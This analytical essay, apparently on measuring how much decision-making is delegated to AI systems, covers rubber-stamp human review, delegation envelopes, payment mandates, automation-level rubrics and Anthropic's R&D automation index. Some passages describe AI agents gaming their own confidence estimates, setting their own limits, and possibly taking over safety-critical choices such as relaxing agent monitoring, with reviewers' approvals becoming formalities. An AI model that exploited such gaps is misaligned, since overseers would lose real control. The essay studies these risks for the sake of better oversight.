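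In the recruitment cases, employers and the regulator, both acting in good faith, classified the same processes differently. Large sums can also depend on the classification. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal. If staff had clicked to approve each deactivation, the dispute would presumably be about how carefully they had reviewed them.

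The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets UK ministers settle some of these disputes through regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define particular kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. Such regulations would make the count more consistent, but the share of decisions attributed to AI could jump on the day one took effect, even if reviewers worked as before.

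The definition depends less on reviewers' minds than it seems to. Whether a review could have changed the result depends on what the reviewer would do if the proposal were wrong, and an auditor can test that by counting how often reviewers reject proposals, or by slipping deliberately wrong ones into the queue and seeing how many they catch. Regulators have been moving towards this approach for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records that the ICO advised firms that year to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO warned that such decisions might count as solely automated. The EDPS goes further and recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on a system, although it offers this as practical advice and not as an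 interpretation of the law.

This reply seems strong enough to rescue the definition, though behavioural evidence can be misleading. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but warn that the count must be corrected for self-censorship, since a subordinate who knows that a project won't pass doesn't propose it. The same could happen with AI systems. If a developer retrains the bank's model on the files that clerks rejected last year, the model may stop proposing such loans. Rejections would then fall towards zero even though the clerks' judgement now shapes every proposal.

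Behavioural tests of the final reviewer can also miss influence from earlier steps. *Behavioural feasible set* notes that AI can sort incoming cases so that managers see only some of them, and can summarise long documents. In the post *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a pseudonymous developer of AI tools in the British government, gives the example of public consultations. If AI labels the themes in thousands of responses, officials may weigh the resulting summary carefully and still choose a different policy from the one they would have chosen after reading the originals.

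The post suggests comparing the distribution of outcomes with AI to the distribution without it, since officials would disagree with one another even without AI. That is a sensible way to measure influence, but influence is broader than delegation. A new textbook would also shift the distribution of officials' conclusions, and nobody would say the textbook had made the decisions. For a count, it is probably cleaner to treat the labelling as a separate decision that officials delegated and the policy as one they made themselves.

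Behavioural tests also reveal more about a reviewer than about any individual decision. Suppose the bank plants 100 wrong proposals in the queue and the clerk catches 30. This is good evidence that many of the clerk's approvals are formalities, and an analyst could use it to estimate what share of the year's approvals were. But it doesn't show whether the clerk read a particular applicant's file.

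## Counting automated action inside limits that people set

Many AI systems handle individual cases without a reviewer, inside limits that someone set in advance. Developers do something similar when they let coding agents run without approving each step. A company might let an AI purchasing agent order office supplies as long as no order exceeds £500. Nobody signs off or reviews the individual order, so the narrow definition and the definition based on meaningful review both count it as the AI's decision. Some people object that this leaves out the person who set the limit.

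### Has the person who sets the limits already decided?

A tenant instructs her bank to pay her landlord £900 on the first of every month. Over the next two years, the bank's computer makes 24 payments that she never looks at. She made one decision and the computer carried it out, so it would be odd to say that the computer made 24 decisions. On what we can call the prior-decision view, any automated action inside limits that people set likewise carries out a decision they have already made.

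American constitutional law has an old version of this view. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, traces it to an 1813 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that took effect only once certain conditions were met. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, describe a later form of the argument, in which Congress gives the president a "policymaking algorithm" that specifies what to do in which circumstances. The president only establishes the facts, and so decides nothing, because Congress decided in advance. Epstein and O'Halloran doubt that most laws work this way, but a defender of the prior-decision view would describe the purchasing agent in the same terms.

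This view also attributes the decision to the people who did most of the thinking. A bank's credit committee may spend weeks studying defaults before it chooses a cut-off, while a clerk spends seconds on a file. If careful thought makes a decision someone's own, the committee has a better claim to the loan decision than most clerks do. The committee can also change the cut-off, and it is accountable for the losses if the cut-off was wrong.

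The opposing view, which we can call the remaining-choice view, is that people delegate whatever choices their limits leave open. If a manager gives an assistant £500 to buy a retirement present, the budget rules out some presents, but the assistant chooses among the rest. The manager may have to answer for that choice even though she didn't make it. The ICO takes a similar position when it declines to count configuring a scoring model as meaningful involvement in a particular hiring decision.

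### Fixed rules and open mandates

One way to tell the two kinds of case apart is to imagine replacing the system with another that obeys the same limits. If the bank replaces its payment software, the landlord still gets £900 on the first of the month, but if the manager sends a different assistant, that assistant may well buy a watch instead. When the replacement can't change the outcome, the limits determined it, and the person made the decision on both views. The views differ only about cases where the replacement can change the outcome.

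Two examples in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* differ in how much choice they leave to the agent. Google introduced AP2 in 2025 as an open standard for agents that pay on a user's behalf. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Any working agent would buy the same shoes at about the same time. In the other, the user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. One agent might pay $960 for the front row and another $300 for seats ten rows back, and both would have followed the instruction.

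Suppose the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a month. In 600 of them, it reorders the same paper from the same supplier when stock falls below a set level. In the other 400, it chooses the product and the supplier. The AI share is 100% under the narrow definition, 40% under the remaining-choice view and zero under the prior-decision view.

A fixed rule can still leave much of a decision to the model. If the bank in the car loan example removes its clerk, every applicant who scores above the committee's cut-off gets a loan. But a different scoring model would give some applicants different scores, so different people would get loans under the same cut-off. The committee's rule settles the outcome only after the model has scored the applicant, and describing that scoring as fact-finding, like the president's, would hide most of the discretion.

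The committee could close this gap by adopting the scoring formula itself. If the formula is a scorecard of ten questions, members can see how it treats a given applicant, and it makes sense to call the result their decision. But if they approve a model with millions of parameters because its average default rate looked good, they have chosen a system to do the judging. There is no sharp boundary between these cases. Tomašev and colleagues note that requests can range from prescriptive instructions to full autonomy over how to pursue each part of a task.

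### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal account of limits. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions a system may take without asking:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of all actions available to the system, and ∧ means "and". An action a belongs to the envelope D only if it fits the task the user meant (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the system's authority (ι). The system must refer the matter to a person or do nothing if an action is outside the envelope, and it must ask if the action is at the boundary.

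In their main example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. The agent must get approval for international trips.

Software often can't be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb add a version based on probability:

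D_α = {a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))}

R(a) measures how serious the action is, and α is the confidence the system needs before it acts. The required confidence stays the same or rises as actions become more serious.

Suppose the purchasing agent needs 90% confidence for orders under £100 and 99% for orders between £100 and £500. It is 95% confident that a £60 order of paper meets all the conditions, so it places the order. If it is equally confident about a £400 chair, it has to ask a person first. Seriousness can also be measured by things other than price. Tomašev and colleagues argue for stricter controls on actions that people can't undo, such as a financial trade or an email to someone outside the company.

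The probabilistic version raises a difficulty for the prior-decision view because, if the agent estimates the probability itself, it helps set its own limits. Suppose the manager has accepted that at most one chair order in a hundred may fall outside her conditions. If the agent reports 99% confidence in a batch of orders but only 90% of them meet the conditions, one in ten falls outside. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed, and they have not tested the framework in practice.

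The envelope can also grow without anyone loosening a limit. Armesto and Kolb show that stricter conditions can only shrink the envelope or leave it unchanged, but this holds only if the set of available actions stays the same. An agent that gains access to a second supplier's catalogue has more to choose from under the same £500 cap.

### Measuring how much the limits leave open

Epstein and O'Halloran wanted to know how much discretion the US Congress gives the executive branch. They studied 257 important laws passed between 1947 and 1992 and calculated two quantities for each. The delegation ratio, r, is the share of the law's major provisions that give the executive discretionary authority. The constraint term, c, depends on how many of 14 types of constraint appear anywhere in the law, such as spending limits, expiry dates and reporting requirements. If k types appear, then

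c = (k/14) × r

d = r − c = r(1 − k/14)

Discretion, d, is therefore the share of provisions that delegate multiplied by one minus the degree of constraint. On average, a law delegated authority in 28% of its provisions and contained 31% of the constraint types, and its discretion was 0.18. Applying the formula to the averages gives nearly 0.20, but the true average is lower because laws that delegated more also tended to contain more types of constraint. Twenty-five laws scored zero, many of them about taxes, and only nine scored above 0.5.

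Suppose we apply the same formula to the purchasing agent, whose mandate has ten provisions. Seven leave a choice to the agent, including the product, the supplier and the quantity. The other three specify which department's budget to use, which card to pay with and where to deliver, so the delegation ratio is 0.7. If the only constraint is the spending cap, discretion is 0.7 × 13/14 = 0.65. If the company adds an expiry date, a monthly report and an outside audit, k rises from 1 to 4 and discretion falls to 0.7 × 10/14 = 0.5.

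The measure's weakness is that it records whether a type of constraint exists but not how tight it is, so a cap of £50 and a cap of £50 million both give 0.65. The monthly report lowers the score even though it rules out no purchases. Bolton and Thrower, who also study executive discretion, object that the measure covers only a small subset of legislation and overlooks key aspects of the laws it does cover. For an AI buyer, the most important aspect it overlooks is probably the tightness of the cap.

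Armesto and Kolb propose measuring the envelope as the share of the system's possible actions that the limits allow. This share falls as the limits tighten. If a £500 cap rules out 100 of the 2,000 items in a catalogue, the agent may buy 95% of them. If a £50 cap rules out 1,400, it may buy 30%. But the share also depends heavily on what else is in the catalogue. If the supplier adds 8,000 items that all cost more than £500, the 95% falls to 19%, even though the agent can buy exactly what it could before.

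### Where financial law draws the line

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, places extra duties on firms that trade by algorithm, so it has to define automated action precisely. Under Article 4(1)(39), as quoted by the EU's securities regulator (ESMA, 2022), trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines "individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it afterwards.

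FCA Handbook's *algorithmic trading* entry, which gives the UK version of the definition, lists the exclusions. A system falls outside the definition if a firm uses it only to:

- route orders to one or more trading venues
- process orders without determining any trading parameter
- confirm orders
- process trades after they have taken place.

Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 100,000 shares in a company, and software splits her order into 400 smaller ones over the day. ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading even though she chose what to buy and how much, because it treats slicing an order as more than routing it. It takes the same view of software that automatically redirects the unfilled part of an order to another venue. According to a supervisory briefing reposted on RegAlert, trading can count as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any one parameter of an order, even if a person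 intervenes in the process.

Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces a related provision that the UK kept from EU law. Under that provision, "no or limited human intervention" covers any system that makes decisions about orders "according to pre-determined parameters" at any stage from initiating them to executing them. This differs sharply from the prior-decision view, because the trading counts as algorithmic even though somebody at the firm presumably chose those parameters.

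The legal definition doesn't match the remaining-choice view either. Suppose a trader sets a program to sell a shareholding as soon as the price falls below £10. The rule leaves the program no choice, and any replacement program would sell at the same point. Read literally, though, the definition covers this program because it determines when to place the order. The definition requires only that software determine part of the order, whether or not the software had any choice.

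*RTS 6* (2015), a draft of the EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, takes an algorithm's potential impact on fair and orderly markets as its guiding principle. It distinguishes algorithms that make investment decisions from algorithms that execute them, and exempts only some of the first kind from testing. A program that picks every share in a portfolio would be exempt if people placed all the orders manually, while a program that splits up orders chosen by a fund manager would need testing. This priority is reasonable because a faulty execution program can flood a market with bad orders in seconds. But it means that market-share figures for algorithmic or high-frequency trading don't measure the share of investment decisions made by software, let alone by AI.

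### Recording consent in advance

AP2 keeps evidence of both the limits and the choice made inside them. Eco, a payments company, dates version 0.2 to April 2026, and further work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees the final basket and approves it. In "Human Not Present" mode, the process has three main steps:

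1. The user approves a set of constraints, such as permitted shops and a maximum price. The signed record of this consent is an "open mandate". The screen on which the user gives consent must run on ordinary deterministic code, without a language model.
2. The agent later assembles a basket and signs a "closed mandate" for that particular purchase with its own cryptographic key.
3. The merchant and the payment provider check the closed mandate against the user's constraints. If the merchant isn't sure the purchase is what the user wanted, it can bring the user back to approve it.

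An analyst with access to these records could calculate the AI share on either view, using the user's signature on the constraints for the prior-decision view and the agent's signature on the purchase for the remaining-choice view. The constraints also indicate how much the agent had left to choose. In one documented sample, the user allows a single model of trainers in one size, from one shop, for up to $200 and within one hour, and the agent buys them for $199. Almost any other agent would have done the same, so both views should treat this as the user's decision.

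The concert tickets are harder to record. Version 0.2 defines two kinds of constraint on the basket, one for permitted merchants and one for permitted items. Neither directly expresses "close to the main stage", so the mandate would need a list of acceptable tickets or a new type of constraint. The shopping agent drafts the mandate before the user signs it, so it would probably also propose what counts as close. If the user approves the list without reading it, the agent has set its own limits, and the problem of rubber-stamped approval recurs at the earlier step of setting limits.

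Ordinary card records can't yet be used to count automated actions taken within limits that people set. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and payment networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework to give them access to this information.

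### Limits that bind nothing

Suppose a company spends £2 million a year on supplies and forbids its AI purchasing agent to spend more than £10 million. On the prior-decision view, every order is still the manager's decision, although she couldn't name one thing the agent bought. She did decide to trust the agent, but that was a decision to delegate. If granting authority counts as making every decision that follows, no decision can ever be delegated, and the AI share of decisions would be zero everywhere.

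American courts have faced a similar problem. Congress may give agencies power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, but Epstein and O'Halloran point out that a standard of reasonableness easily satisfies this. The equivalent for a purchasing agent would be an instruction to "buy sensibly". The Supreme Court ruled against Congress in two such cases in 1935, over a law that gave President Roosevelt broad powers to regulate industry. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* concludes from the many failed challenges since then that the doctrine applies only to the most sweeping delegations without standards. Legal scholar Coglianese (2019) argues that the principle's intelligibility is only one of the features that determine how much power Congress has handed over.

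The courts, however, are asking whether a delegation is lawful. A lawful delegation is still a delegation, so their tolerance of very loose limits doesn't support the prior-decision view. That view is convincing for the rent payments because the tenant's instruction fixes the outcome, but it becomes less convincing as the limits widen.

The remaining-choice view works well for the £10 million cap, where it attributes nearly every order to the agent. It works less well for tight limits, because almost every limit leaves something open. The tenant's standing order lets the bank's computer pay at 2:00 or 2:05 in the morning, so if any latitude counts, the rent payments are the computer's decisions. The sensible fix is to count only latitude over something that matters to the person who set the limits or to the people affected. This makes the count less objective, since five minutes is irrelevant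 to a landlord but can be worth a lot of money to a share trader.

Whether a limit binds depends on the available options as well as its wording. A £500 cap rules out nothing if the most expensive item on sale costs £200, so an analyst would do better to count how often the cap blocked an order or sent the agent to a cheaper product.

### Small permitted acts that add up to a large one

Suppose the purchasing agent, still limited to £500 per order, replaces all of the company's office equipment within a year by placing 400 orders averaging £450. Every order is within the cap, but the total is £180,000, and the manager would have insisted on approving a single purchase of that size.

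On the prior-decision view, she permitted each order and so presumably decided on all of them together, although she never considered the total. The remaining-choice view correctly counts the 400 orders as small delegated decisions, but it omits the large one, which was to re-equip the office. Weighting the orders by money would capture the total spent but still wouldn't show that they amounted to one project.

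Armesto and Kolb deal with this by adding a condition on the whole sequence of actions:

D* = {(a₁, …, aₖ) : every aⱼ is in its envelope Dⱼ, and G(a₁, …, aₖ) holds}

G covers properties that no single action has, such as cumulative risk or the order of the steps. In one example, an employee may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but the company forbids anyone to do both in the same workflow.

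In AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification, an "amount range" limits each payment, and a "budget" limits the running total when the agent may reuse a mandate. With the specification's sample values, an agent that may pay up to $100.50 a month, 12 times, could spend $1,206, but a budget of $1,000 would stop it before it reached that total. Both the budget and the maximum number of payments are optional. A mandate for daily payments of up to $100, with neither of these and no early expiry date, would let an agent spend $36,500 in a year. Each budget also covers only one mandate, so a user who signs five has to add up the budgets to find the overall limit.

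The best way to count these cases is probably to treat the total as a separate decision. If the manager had set an annual budget of £180,000 for office equipment, she would have decided how much the company could spend, and the agent would have decided what to buy. Without a budget, she delegated both decisions. The fund manager whose software slices her order did set a total, because she chose the 100,000 shares before the software placed any of the 400 orders. Her order log and the purchasing agent's could look much the same, with hundreds of small transactions that nobody approved individually. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to find out whether anyone had set the total before the first order.

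## Grading delegation on a scale instead of counting it

All the definitions so far require an analyst to mark each decision as delegated or not, but a bank can hand its car loan decisions over to software gradually. At first, the clerk reads every file and treats the model's score as one opinion among several. Later she sees only a summary and a recommendation. Then the bank stops requiring her approval and gives her an hour to stop each payment. After that, it sends her a list of the previous day's loans, and finally it sends her nothing.

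The narrow AI share jumps from 0% to 100% when the bank stops requiring the clerk's approval, and none of the other changes affects it. People who prefer a scale argue that a yes-or-no count discards most of what a manager would want to know. A scale can show each change, and it can show the early ones while the bank still has time to reconsider. The analyst also doesn't have to settle whether the clerk or the model "really" made the decision.

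### Older scales

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards, it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards. The car loan with a clerk who clicks "approve" is at level 5.

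In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The bank's software gathers and analyses the information and pays out the loan with almost no help, but a person still has to click to select the action. A single level for the whole loan would have to be a compromise between the levels of the four functions.

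*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can only watch and, if necessary, stop the agent. The clerk is roughly an approver.

These scales describe how one system works with the people around it. To say how much of an organisation's work is at each level, someone also has to list the work and grade every item.

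### Epoch AI's rubric

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed such a list for research and development (R&D) at AI companies. The research group wanted to track directly how close AI is to automating AI research. Economists usually study automation with O*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations, but its task descriptions are too broad for that. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software.

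Epoch AI instead listed more than 60 tasks in six categories. One category covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping large computer clusters healthy and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch AI split a task if AI seemed likely to automate two parts of it at very different times. It also tried to be more specific about tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI will do them.

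Epoch AI's staff then rated each task from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1: Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or wording | Work as they did before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the calls and join the parts together |
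| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the outputs |
| 5: Autonomous | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The levels combine how much of the work AI does, how closely people direct it and whether they approve the result. These usually change together, but not always. Suppose an agent picks the next experiment and starts it without asking, while people write the code, interpret the results and draft the paper. If the task is "run a research project", the agent does little of the work but makes the most important choice, so a rater might give it a 2 based on the work or a 4 based on the choice.

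The top three levels matter most for counting decisions. At level 3, people still make the decisions. At level 4, AI makes most of the choices along the way and people approve the result. At level 5, there is little or no human approval. The narrow definition therefore counts roughly the tasks at level 5. The broader definition also counts the level 4 tasks where approval is a formality, but the rubric doesn't separate these from tasks where people check the result carefully before approving it.

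Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and presents the list as a first attempt. It also warns that the tasks may change. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings for one another, but AI systems may not need to. An index that includes memo-writing could stay below 100% even after AI had taken over the research.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic applied the rubric to its own research in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result alongside figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company said it aimed to close the gap between what leading AI developers know and what the public knows.

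The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew out about 15,000 model development tasks.
2. It arranged these into 542 headings at several levels of detail, of which 378 are the most specific categories.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks.
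4. A separate Claude model, acting as a grader, assigned the automation levels.

The results for August 2026 depend heavily on where one draws the line:

| Cut-off | Share of measured AI R&D work |
|---|---|
| Level 5 | 0% |
| Level 4 or above | 26% |
| Level 3 or above | Over 90% |

From the same ratings, a journalist could truthfully write that AI does none of this research by itself, that it leads about a quarter of it, or that it does large parts of nearly all of it. Any of the three numbers could appear in a headline as "the share of AI research done by AI".

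Level 3 seems too low a cut-off for delegation, since people still make the decisions at that level. Level 5 is probably too high. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run failed and then approves the fix, Claude has still chosen which logs to read, which explanations to test and when to stop looking. The zero at level 5 refers to whole areas of work, each containing many smaller decisions, so it doesn't mean that a person approved every choice. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, far too many for its staff to have approved one by one.

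The choice of cut-off also affects forecasts. The share at level 4 rose by at least 25 percentage points between February and August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. A forecaster who used level 3 would start from a share already close to its maximum. One who used only the share at level 5 would have no rise to extrapolate, even though full automation would appear at that level.

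The use of Claude as grader deserves some caution, even apart from Anthropic's interest in the result. At least 64% of the work is at level 3 and 26% at level 4, so the number depends on how well the grader separates "large parts under close direction" from "most of the task from a high-level request". Suppose the grader puts one in ten level-3 items at level 4 by mistake and makes no other errors. If x is the true share at level 4 and 90% of the work is at one of the two levels, then

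0.26 = x + 0.1(0.9 − x)

and x is about 19%. If the grader instead puts one in ten level-4 items at level 3, the true share is about 29%. Errors of the same rate do more damage in one direction because there is so much more work at level 3. People could check this by grading a random sample of the tasks themselves, though they would also disagree with one another on some of them.

The sample may also miss decisions that were never written down. Tasks such as fixing code leave a written record, but a decision that two research directors reach over lunch may leave no trace until its consequences appear. Such decisions are likely to be among the most important.

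### Whether levels can be averaged

It is tempting to reduce the ratings to one number by taking the average level. Let Pₖ be the share of work at level k or above, and let sₖ be the score given to level k, with level 0 scoring zero. The average score is then

average = Σ (sₖ − sₖ₋₁)Pₖ

where k runs from 1 to 5. If the scores are simply the level numbers, every step is worth 1 and the average is P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅. For Anthropic, P₅ is 0, P₄ is 0.26, and the other three are each between 0.9 and 1. The average level is therefore between 2.96 and 3.26, or 59% to 65% of the maximum.

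That would give a fourth headline number, but it isn't justified because the levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Nothing in the rubric makes the step from "marginal" to "assists" as large as the step from "collaborates" to "leads". The size of a change also depends on the scale used. Removing the clerk from the car loan moves the decision one step out of five on Epoch AI's scale, but between two and five steps out of nine on Sheridan and Verplank's, depending on whether anybody hears about the loan afterwards.

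We could replace the level numbers with invented scores for the share of a task's decisions that AI settles: 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 100%. The levels would stay in the same order and no rating would change, but Anthropic's average would fall to about 22% or 23%.

The choice of scores can also reverse rankings. If one company has half its work at level 1 and half at level 4, and a second has all its work at level 3, the second has the higher average level, at 3 against 2.5. But with the invented scores, the first averages 30.5% and the second 10%. The ranking depends on whether the scale treats every step as equal or assumes that most decisions pass to AI at level 4.

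The formula shows when a comparison doesn't depend on the choice of scores. If one company's share of work at or above each level is at least as large as another's, then each term in its sum is at least as large, and its average can't be lower under any scores that rise with the levels. The same is true of one company at two dates. So if none of Anthropic's cut-off shares fell between February and August, we can say that automation didn't fall under any such scores. The size of any rise does depend on the scores. If 25% of the work moved from level 3 to level 4, the average would rise by 5% of the maximum with equal steps and by 12.5% with the invented scores.

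Schools average grades, which are also ordinal, and the averages are useful for rough comparisons among students who take similar courses. But the points a school assigns to an A or a B are at least public and stable. Anyone who averages automation levels should have to defend the value of each step, perhaps by measuring how many human decisions remain in a sample of tasks at each level. Until then, publishing the whole distribution is better. Anthropic's three shares are already more informative than an average would be.

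### Apollo Research's objection to totals

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research replied that even these shares are too coarse. They separate work, review and decision-making, and a company can be far along in one and hardly started in another. In this respect, the categories resemble the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Decision-making includes direction-setting, which is choosing research questions and the experiments to answer them, and authorisation, which is approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong.

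An AI system can lead a task, and so count as level 4, without choosing the direction of research. Wheatley describes a worry that AI will move from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, and gives that choice as an example. If a system leads the repair of a failed training run, a person has already decided what to train. If it leads the choice of the next experiment, which is also on Epoch AI's list, it has taken over some direction-setting. Both tasks count as level 4, so a rise in the total could come from either.

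Authorisation is even harder to find in the index. Epoch AI's list includes whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project and what to add to the main model. Pistillo and colleagues note that the list omits safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. AI could take over an omitted decision without changing the index. Anthropic is considering a requirement that people review and approve certain decisions, but it hasn't specified which ones.

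Pistillo and colleagues object mainly that a total can hide a closed loop, their term for a line of research in which AI leads every task. In a recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction.

A total can completely hide how AI-led tasks are distributed. In an invented example, a company has ten lines of research, and each involves the same ten kinds of task, from choosing experiments to writing up results. AI leads 26 of the 100 combinations. It could lead two or three tasks in every line, with people working closely on all the rest. Or it could lead all ten tasks in two lines and six in a third. The total is 26% in both cases.

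Reporting the level for each kind of task, which Pistillo and colleagues also want, would not distinguish the two cases. In both, AI could lead each kind of task in two or three of the ten lines, so the two tables would be identical. The loops appear only if the company also groups tasks by project. The proposal therefore includes a separate flag for any line of research in which AI leads everything. The flag depends on how a company defines a "line of research", so it could avoid the flag by merging a fully AI-led project with a larger one.

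Such a loop may also not be fully closed, because Pistillo and colleagues set the threshold at level 4, where people still supervise the work and approve the outputs. Calling the project effectively automated is fair if the supervisors approve whatever arrives, but seems too strong if they understand the project and sometimes stop it. The levels don't show how closely the supervisors check the work, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals to see how many they catch.

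Pistillo and colleagues would also measure what agents can do with their autonomy, especially how much computing power they may use for experiments at their own discretion. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips and one that designs new kinds of model could both be at level 4. But the designer could shape how the next model is trained and tested, and with a large computing budget it could run many more experiments before needing approval. This combination of influence and computing power matters more than the average level to someone worried about losing control of AI research, though the original index is probably good enough for a manager who wants to know where staff time goes.

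### Automation levels and the pace of research

Many people care about the index because they expect automation to speed up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the speed more directly. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

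The 26% can't be converted into a speed. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows why. If AI does a fraction p of the work in no time and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

AI could add a factor of at most about 1.35 if p = 0.26, and 10 if p = 0.9. METR's factor of 2 falls between these and would correspond to p = 0.5. The comparison is rough because the shares of work may not be shares of time, and better models are not the same as faster work. But it suggests that AI's help with tasks it doesn't lead accounts for a good part of the acceleration, which a count of level 4 tasks alone would miss.

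METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of outside checks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A policymaker who waited for the share at level 5 to rise above zero might therefore act too late.

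Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, doubt that any one metric can track both automation and its effects. They propose 14, ranging from tests of what AI can do to the share of research spending that goes to capital. For companies that want to know how automation affects oversight, they suggest starting with the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do. Researcher time is measured in hours, so an analyst can add and average it without deciding how far apart "collaborates" and "leads" are, but the total doesn't show which decisions people still made.

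Metrics can be more informative in combination than alone. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI use in high-stakes decisions rose along with the number of defects in AI-generated research. More AI use with fewer defects might mean that the company had delegated sensibly, but an automation index would rise by the same amount in both cases.

Chan and colleagues recognise that companies will want to keep some of these figures secret, and suggest that governments collect them in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect commercial secrets but make closed loops even harder to see, since they would combine one company's fully AI-led project with every other company's work. A regulator who shares Apollo Research's concern would need each company's figures, broken down by project, even if the public saw only the total.

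## How to tell a real review from a formality

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests the high rate means many people click through by reflex, although it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

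The 97% approval rate could come from two very different users. One reads every command and finds nearly all of them fine. The other approves without looking and refuses now and then because she has changed her mind about the task. If approving without looking counts as delegating, the first user has delegated almost nothing and the second almost everything, but their approval logs look the same.

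To see why the log can't separate them, let q be the share of proposals that are wrong, s the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of sound proposals that she rejects. The override rate is then

o = qs + (1 − q)f

The log supplies o, which is 3% here, but many combinations of the other three quantities produce it:

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals (q) | Wrong ones rejected (s) | Sound ones rejected (f) |
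|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good AI system | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Careless, with a poor AI system | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Rejects at random | Any share | 3% | 3% |

An AI system's accuracy also doesn't prove that anyone reviewed its work. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a boss will check a well-informed subordinate less, so the reviewer may have stopped reading the AI's output because it is nearly always right. Her approvals would then be correct, but still a formality.

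### Override rates

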